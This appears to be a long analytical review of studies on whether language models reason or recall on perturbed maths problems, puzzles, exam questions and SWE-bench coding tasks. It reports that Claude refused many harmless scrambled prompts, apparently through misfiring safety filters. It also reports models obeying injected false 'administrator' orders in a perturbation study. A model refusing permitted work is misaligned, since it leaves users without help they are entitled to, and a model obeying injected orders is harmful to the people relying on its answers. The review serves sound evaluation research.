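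The test that Ivanova and colleagues used ignores the fact that each new problem is a version of an old one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models and used this pairing. Their statistical model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_t + b·V

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a_t is a baseline for template t, and V is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. If b is below zero, new versions lower the odds of a correct answer even after allowing for how hard each template is. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. If nothing had changed, about one in 20 would do so by chance. Some of the changes are therefore probably real, but most models still showed none that the test could detect.

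### Larger numbers

In the toy template, the ranges for the total and the answer exclude the original values. The new numbers are larger, and language models make more mistakes with larger numbers. To estimate the effect on the toy problem, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got additions of different lengths right. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, even if it set up every step correctly, would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The difference, 4.5 points, is not far from the model's overall fall of 5.9. But the estimated difference for Llama3-8B was only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

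Mirzadeh and colleagues checked calculations that Gemma2-9B had written out in its solutions. On the original problems, 98.9% were correct, compared with 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points. Gemma2-9B's score fell by about 8 points, so calculation mistakes could explain some of the fall but not most of it.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems contain systematically larger numbers across the whole set, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close to the originals. To measure this, Długosz's team added the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so each extra digit adds about 1. The sum is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.3 for the invented version in the table.

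They also tested the eight affected models with four other prompts. Two changed the wording or layout of the example solutions, and two asked for a short computer program, which then did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of these prompts. In half of the remaining cases, it was no longer significant after they allowed for the size of the numbers. These results show that a fall measured with one prompt can depend too much on that prompt to support a general claim about reasoning. They don't prove that there is no effect, especially with only 100 templates.

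### Longer problems

Adding clauses had a much larger effect than changing numbers. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the same call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The hardest version also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

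Gemma2-9B solved 79.1% of the ordinary new problems, 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 88.0% with two extra clauses, and o1-preview didn't fall at all. Unlike new names or numbers, extra clauses make the task harder and add steps where a model can make a mistake, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut.

Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, which they take as evidence of pattern matching. If every clause added one step with the same chance of a mistake, each drop should be smaller than the last, because it would remove the same fraction of a shrinking score. But some clauses add more than one step. The discount in the phone problem requires the model to compare the bill with $10 and then calculate a percentage, so the later clauses may simply be harder.

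The scores also varied more from set to set as the problems got longer. Ivanova and colleagues explain this with the formula p(1 − p)/100 for the variance of a score on 100 questions, which is largest when p is 50%. A drop in score from 80% toward 50% would therefore increase the variation even if the model worked the same way. The formula can't explain all of the variation, because it allows a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the reported values with two extra clauses were 6.0 for Gemma2-9B and 6.3 for Phi-3.5-mini. The sets may have had fewer than 100 questions, or the questions within a set may not have varied independently.

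### Clauses that should not matter

GSM-NoOp produced the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points lower than on GSM8K, GPT-4o about 32 points lower, and o1-preview about 19 points lower. Ivanova and colleagues found that these drops were significant for all 25 models, and they consider this the most interesting result in the study.

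Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave some models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. This didn't help most of the models they report. Showing solutions to other problems with irrelevant clauses didn't help either. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a "discount" appears. Ivanova and colleagues note that the first result also fits poorly with the pattern-matching explanation, because a good pattern matcher should have copied the steps from the eight solutions.

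A model could also subtract the small kiwis by treating them as relevant, since people who write school problems seldom include a number without a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses in the same style. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed.

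One approved clause mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. A rejected clause gave last month's sale price for the same item, which a reader might take as the price to use. Scores fell about as much as in the original study with all 945 clauses, but by 0 to 2 points with the 117 approved ones, a drop that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that unclear questions caused much of the fall in scores on the new test. It is weaker evidence about the original test, since nobody outside Apple can check how many of its clauses were unclear. The kiwi problem doesn't seem very ambiguous, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. A language model also decided which clauses were irrelevant, so the filter may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 approved about three times as many clauses as GPT-5.5 and often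 disagreed with it, though the falls in scores were still too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the questions to people and counting how many subtract the small kiwis would be a better test of whether the clauses are unclear than either model's judgment.

Irrelevant material also had little effect on stronger models in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), which added whole sentences to GSM8K problems. Four commercial models' scores fell by only 3% to 4%, even when the added sentences contained numbers and outnumbered the original ones two to one. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 97% in one series of these tests.

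### Newer models and automatic rewriting

Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in the GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic studies. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open-weight models in June 2026 for *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Their method doesn't need handwritten templates. A language model turns each problem into a formula, which must reproduce the original answer, and then proposes new numbers. Ordinary code computes the new answer, and the language model lists the words to change in the problem.

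For the problem about Natalia, the formula is a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2. Changing the values to a = 30 and d = 5 means she sells clips to 30 friends in April and "a fifth as many" in May, for a total of 30 + 6 = 36. Barker and colleagues tried this on the 1,885 of 2,000 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and only 732 passed all the automatic checks.

| Model (parameters) | 2,000 original problems | 732 rewritten problems |
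|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma4 (31 billion) | 81.4% | 74.2% |

Barker and colleagues report falls of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4, but they measure each fall from 100%, and only GPT-OSS had answered all the source problems correctly. DeepSeek-R1 got 1,659 of the 2,000 original problems right, so it solved at most 88% of the 1,885 source problems. Gemma4 solved at most 86%. If the 732 problems are typical of the source problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell by at most about 7 points and Gemma4 by at most about 12.

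GPT-OSS's fall of 12 points is probably also too large. The researchers chose problems that it had already solved, so its score could only go down, and some of those answers may have been lucky. Running it again on the same 732 problems with their original numbers would show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

The selection visibly affected scores on MAWPS, a collection of shorter problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the originals and 96.6% on the rewritten ones, and Gemma4's score also rose. New numbers are unlikely to have helped, so the problems that passed the checks were probably easier or had fewer mistakes in their answer keys. On MultiArith, another set of short problems, all three models solved at least 98% of the rewritten problems.

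Faulty questions and unreadable answers may also have lowered the GSM8K scores. No one checked every rewritten problem by hand, and a rewrite can change a number in one place but miss a second mention of it. Barker and colleagues also warn that the marking program may have failed to read some models' answers because they were too long or badly formatted. That might explain why two models from 2025 or later scored only 81% to 83% on the original problems, although GPT-4o had reached 95% in 2024.

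Other recent tests suggest that the type of change matters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. Spelling errors, however, lowered scores in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 100 GSM8K problems containing errors such as keyboard slips. Depending on the type of error, the model's score fell from 97% to 93% or 82%. In its "thinking" mode, which reasons at greater length, it fell from 96% to 87% or 73%. With so few problems, the gap between the two modes could be chance, and some errors may have made a problem hard for anyone to read.

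Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both frontier models when they came out in 2026, have been tested with irrelevant clauses and with spelling errors. Neither test compared original GSM8K problems with versions in which only the numbers had changed. The closest evidence on that is from GPT-4o, whose score fell by a tenth of a point in 2024.

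## Reasoning models on altered competition problems and puzzles

Reasoning models lost less accuracy than most other models on the altered medical and arithmetic questions, and the best of them solve more than 90% of the problems in the competition benchmark MATH. They could be working each problem out or recognising its form and following a familiar solution. Researchers have tried to determine which by altering competition problems, logic puzzles and exam questions.

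Some changes to a problem don't affect its mathematics or its answer. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition, and told models how to unscramble them. In one version, they alternated the words of two problems and asked for a solution to the first only. The text begins "Let Let p ABCD be be the a least tetrahedron prime such number that". Keeping every other word, starting with the first, recovers the opening of the first problem, "Let p be the least prime number".

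Other changes keep the look of a problem but give it a new answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters a problem in which three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second speaker must also sit in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

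A model that recognises the original problem and repeats its answer will be right on the scrambled text but wrong on the round-table version, where it will still answer 1/12. Only changes that alter the correct answer, as the round table does, can reveal this repetition. A lower score on scrambled text must have another cause, such as a mistake in unscrambling it.

### Competition problems with new answers

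Twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH for Huang and colleagues. The simple version, usually with new numbers, needs the same method as the original. The hard version involves a similarly small edit, but the original method no longer works. Both versions have new answers. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, including these six:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
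|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three reasoning models lost almost nothing on the simple version, so they can't have been repeating memorized answers to the originals. MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, seems to have relied much more on recall. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After a simple change to the problems, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. In contrast, o1-mini scored almost the same on both sets of originals (94% and 95%).

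All 18 models did worse on the hard version, where the old method no longer works, but its problems are also harder because the students were supposed to write versions that need more advanced skills. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to estimate how often models had applied the old method or assumptions without checking that they still fitted. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation.

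At that rate, o1-mini misses 8 or 9 of every 100 hard problems because it applies memorised methods, which is about half of its fall in accuracy. The sample of answers is so small that o1-mini's true share could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. Identifying the cause of an error also takes judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve the altered round-table problem, but not reliably. It succeeded in half of 20 attempts, and in about three of the ten failures it treated the new condition as the old one.

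In another test, Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before the hard version. This sometimes lowered scores, apparently because the models missed the difference and copied the example.

### Trivial puzzles and typing errors

Greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the results of Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, who tried to make their altered puzzles as trivial as possible. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. In one, a prisoner needs exactly 4 litres of water to escape, and one of his jugs already holds 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything. Leading models solved nearly all of the original puzzles, but did much worse on the variants:

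| Model | Variants solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues label the first three models "thinking" and the last three "non-thinking", and compare the two from each company. OpenAI's pair differed most, with 48 variants that only o3 solved and 3 that only GPT-4o solved. These are different models, though, so longer reasoning may not fully explain o3's lead.

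The researchers attribute the errors to "phantom recall", in which a model reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits. Some of the errors have a more innocent explanation. In one familiar puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the answer is 0.

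GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people would read it the same way, because choosing at random from one option makes little sense and a typo is the obvious explanation.

An error on a variant of a riddle about a condemned man is harder to excuse. He must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. One model's response recommended the lions, saying they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. That is the solution to the usual riddle, in which the lions haven't eaten for three years. The response could have flagged "three days" as a possible typo, but instead it claimed that lions can't survive three days without food or water.

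Strict marking may have lowered the scores further. Graders had to compare each answer with a single reference answer, even when another answer was plausible. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur. The reference answer is that the dog is bald, so answering that the river was frozen counts as wrong.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models not to use memorised solutions or assume a "standard" interpretation. Five small open-weight models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points. The highest-scoring of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. If the models had mostly been correcting what they took to be typos, an instruction to take the wording literally should have helped more. But small models may not follow such instructions well, and the prompt also told them to read the problem twice and check their work, so the gain could have several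 causes.

### Scrambled problems with the same answers

Golikov and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, altered in 13 ways. They reversed words or sentences, inserted "not not" before adjectives and numbers, wrote the text in zigzags or around the edge of a rectangle, and mixed two problems together. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the open-weight models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

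Claude's low scores came mostly from refusals. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, possibly because its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The 52% is therefore a poor measure of how well Claude solves scrambled problems.

The open-weight models seem to have had trouble unscrambling the text. When the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When they ran up and down the columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen about 1%. A person with pen and paper can decode either grid, but writing a word down a column breaks a language model's usual tokens into separate characters. The scrambling leaves the mathematics unchanged but adds a second task that is harder for these models than for people.

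The limit on output length also explains some failures. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and solved none of them, so many of its answers probably reached the limit. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column problems, so at most about 40% of its answers can have reached the limit, which doesn't explain most of its failures.

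As a control, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, with no scrambling and a limit of 128,000 tokens, and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. Doing a lot of work first can therefore lower accuracy by itself, and unscrambling a problem adds such work. Asking the models only to write out the unscrambled text would measure decoding errors more directly.

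GPT-5.4's small drop in score shows that it can unscramble text and then solve the problem, but not that it works out the mathematics from scratch. Unscrambling an AIME problem recovers the original text, and the model may then recall the published solution.

### An economics exam with red herrings

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tests models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics exam problems, each with one correct answer. The problems have not appeared in public in their current form, so recall of published solutions is less of a concern. A second version of each problem includes a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but has no bearing on the solution. The problems are typically about 226 words long, and the red herring adds about 37. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain the answer, which gave 45,402 usable responses.

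The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't noticeably reduce the harm from the red herring. Akimitsu also compared models according to whether they reasoned at length before giving a visible answer:

| Type of model | Number | Without red herring | With red herring | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
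|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the groups' point drops differ by amounts that could easily be due to chance. Reasoning does appear to help when each drop is divided by the starting score, as in the last column. Models without a reasoning mode started with fewer correct answers and lost a larger share of them. The models in the three groups also differ in size, age and maker, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

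With the red herring, models that reason by default changed their answers more often across the five runs. Models without a reasoning mode changed theirs less often, so they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Both effects are statistically significant but tiny, at about one extra change in every 13 sets of five runs for the first group and one fewer in every 12 for the second, which has only five models.

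The "more confident" in the title rests on weak evidence. In a separate request, Akimitsu asked models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, which is different from asking how sure they were of their answers. The red herring lowered the average rating by 0.18, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Wrong answers were still hard to spot from the response alone. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose final answer followed from the reasoning barely changed (85.9% to 84.6%), so most wrong answers were consistent with the faulty reasoning that led to them.

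Output limits don't explain these results. Akimitsu reran the responses that hit the limit and excluded the 133 that were still incomplete, which were spread evenly across the versions. The red herrings also didn't make responses longer. Unclear wording is harder to rule out. In grade-school arithmetic, irrelevant clauses did much less harm once GPT-5.5 had removed the ambiguous ones, and nobody has reported a similar check of these red herrings. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. Giving economists both versions of the exam could show whether the added passages mislead them as well.

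### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

Irrelevant sentences did little harm to stronger models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, which used much easier problems. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight model phi4-mini on 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school problems, with five levels of severity. It counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 80% of its ordinary score.

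None of the four models' scores collapsed on reworded problems, even at the highest level. On a scale that gives more weight to larger changes, o4-mini scored 96.5% on the reworded problems and 98.0% on the originals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.7% and 94.3%. When the problems contained irrelevant sentences, only GPT-4o-mini's score collapsed.

All four models collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. At the lowest level these were mild suggestions, at the second they hinted at a wrong operation, and at the highest they were worded as orders from an administrator. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the second level, phi4-mini at the fourth, and the other two only at the highest. This may not be a failure of reasoning, because a model that follows a false order may still be able to solve the problem, in which case its error is in choosing which instruction to follow.

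The study also made some questions unanswerable, so the right response was to object. An LLM judge scored how clearly each model objected.

| Why the question has no answer | Average score for objecting |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92% to 95% |
| It relies on fabricated evidence | 78% to 90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36% to 74% |
| It involves an invented entity | 33% to 67% |
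| Its premise is impossible | 7% to 8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

An invented example of an impossible premise is a worker paid by the hour for a 30-hour day. On such problems, three of the models nearly always did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt requested a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, but the same models objected readily when information was missing. They may have been better at detecting missing information, which prevents a calculation, than an impossible premise, which doesn't. They may also have treated the premise as a slip or a piece of fiction, as a pupil might, though a careful answer would mention the problem. The phi4-mini result is surprising because this model was the weakest at ordinary arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers, including its own, so a human check would be worthwhile.

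### Controls for the competing explanations

Each explanation for the lower scores calls for a different control.

| Explanation | Control | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a memorised answer | New numbers that change the answer but not the method | Huang and colleagues |
| A guess that the question contains a typing error | A statement that the wording is intentional | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, in part, with their stricter prompt |
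| An output limit | Rerunning or excluding unfinished answers | Akimitsu |
| Recall of a memorised method, or greater difficulty | The altered problem retold so that it no longer resembles the original | None of the five studies |

The last control matters most for deciding whether models follow a problem's familiar form. The altered round-table problem could become one about picking three beads in order from a ring of ten, with the same answer of 1/36. If a model fails the bead version as often as the round-table version, the altered problem is hard for it. If it solves the bead version but still answers 1/12 for the round table, the familiar form is misleading it.

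Without this control, the puzzles are better evidence of recall than the competition problems, because the puzzle variants were meant to be easier than the originals. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report that people did better than the models on these variants. But the typing-error explanation is more plausible for the puzzles, since a trivial version of a famous puzzle looks like a mistake. It doesn't apply to the round-table problem, whose new condition is clear and sensible.

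### Which findings cover frontier models of 2026

Golikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on scrambled text, and Akimitsu tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on an economics exam. All five were frontier models when they came out in 2026. Akimitsu ran every model at its default setting, so Claude Opus 4.7 answered without its reasoning mode. Neither study changed the correct answers.

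The studies that changed the problems' correct answers used older models. The newest reasoning models in the competition-maths test are from the o1 and Gemini 2.0 generation, and the commercial models in the puzzle test date from October 2024 to May 2025. The study of conflicting instructions and impossible premises appeared in August 2026, but its strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025. None of the five studies shows whether a frontier reasoning model of 2026 would still answer 1/12.

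*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) comes closest to filling this gap. It tested nine models on genuine riddles and on plain questions that were written like riddles but had no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the plain questions, and they looked for a trick in about half of the plain ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated most of the plain questions as plain, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

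Models that could recite more riddles almost word for word also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is consistent with models recalling the answers, but a more capable model might both remember more text and reason better, and nine models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

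## Leaked solutions and faulty tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench

It is easier to document that a model has memorized a solution in programming than in riddles or maths, because the reference solution is a particular piece of code that has often been public for years. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit programs. Every task in it comes from a published program with a published fix, so a model that recalls the fix can score too high. Some of the benchmark's tests also reject correct programs, which can make scores too low.

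### How a bug report becomes a task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

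In each task, the model gets the text of an issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The model edits the code without seeing the tests, and a grading program then runs two groups of them. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and should now pass. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and should still pass, which helps check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

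The grading does not directly use the original fix, which researchers call the gold patch, so a different solution can pass. But programmers wrote the tests to accompany that fix, and the tests can depend on its details.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on tasks from before and after 2023. Given the files it had to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models also showed little difference, though GPT-4, tested on a sample, solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones. The researchers found this largely reassuring, but with scores this low, an effect of recall would be hard to detect.

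### Choosing 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that the library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the program displays a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour.

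GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified became a standard item in model announcements. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.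 They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require details of the original fix that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Too wide: the tests check for functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task with tests that are too narrow comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user complains that pylint's program for drawing diagrams of code ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for the diagram to show "a : String". The developers' fix added a helper function, and their tests load it as `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model can therefore write code that draws the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because the test file stops with an error when it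 can't find `get_annotation`.

In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check more than the description asks for. The original pull request fixed three problems in one function, and the tests cover all three. The description mentions only one, so models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is less than three points above the best score at the time. The other 362 tasks may also contain faults. Since o3 usually passed them, the more likely fault is a test so loose that an incorrect program passes.

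### Fixes that models could recite

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new information about the task appeared in the answers. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the information itself.

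OpenAI published one strong example for each model. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a task about a bug that let usernames end with a line break. It produced details of the task text and the gold patch, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence from another task's description and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a third fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word.

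Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Claude quoted lines that the fix deleted, so it could have reproduced them from older copies of the library without having been trained on the fix. The hint given to GPT-5.2 contained half of the condition it had to write, but not the half about passwords. Gemini's answer is hard to explain unless its training data included the fix.

OpenAI chose these examples from a search designed to find strong cases, and it competes on the benchmark with the makers of two of the three models. It concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, but didn't publish how many tasks each could recite, so the examples can't show how many points recall adds to a score.

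To measure how common recall is, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed issues piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. Experts looked in the models' output for information the models had not been given. The paper reports clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for each model, and recall of the fix or its tests in more than 18%.

A model that knows a library well can often guess which file contains a bug, so naming the right file doesn't prove that it has seen the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports an earlier study in which models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench cases, but also in up to 53% of cases outside the benchmark. Reproducing the fix is harder to explain as a guess, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models reproduce fixes far more often for SWE-bench than for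 comparable code elsewhere.

Some tasks contain the solution, so a model doesn't need to remember it. *Cross-Context Verification* also cites a 2024 manual check in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments contained the solution.

### How recall gets past a faulty test

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked fixes raise them. The two errors interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the unstated details that a narrow test requires.

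One task from the web framework Django can be passed only by adding a new parameter, `edit_only`. The description doesn't explicitly ask for it, so a programmer who had only the description would have little reason to add it. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a tentative note that `edit_only` was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2 (the correct version is 4.1).

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well or by following the project's conventions, so recall on these tasks added at most 6.2 points to its score.

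Memorized fixes can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that 418 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are sound and the other 82 can be passed only by a model that has memorized the original fix. One model solves 90% of the sound tasks and has memorized no fixes, so it passes 376 tasks and scores 75.2%. Another solves only 85% of the sound tasks but has memorized the fixes for 31 of the other 82. It passes 355 + 31 = 386 tasks and scores 77.2%, although it is worse at programming.

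### The same bugs in renamed code

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do worse when familiar code looks unfamiliar. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and other parts of the code, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program then restored the original names in the agent's edits so that the usual tests could grade them.

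| Model | Original tasks | Issue reworded | Code renamed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored 56.7% on the original tasks and 42.3% with all four changes, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

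Rewording the issue barely changed the agents' scores, while renaming the code lowered them by 6 to 7 points. The agents also needed more steps, mostly to navigate the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and produced the same fix both times.

New names could also make the code harder to understand for someone who had never seen it, since `QuerySet` describes its contents better than `LedgerSuite` does. As a control, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with both the original and the changed code. It took 8% more steps after the changes, compared with 76% more on Verified.

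The difference in steps supports their explanation that the agents had relied on familiarity. The unchanged score is weaker evidence because it represents only 19 solved tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks. The gap between 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks does not measure contamination either, because the newer tasks may be harder.

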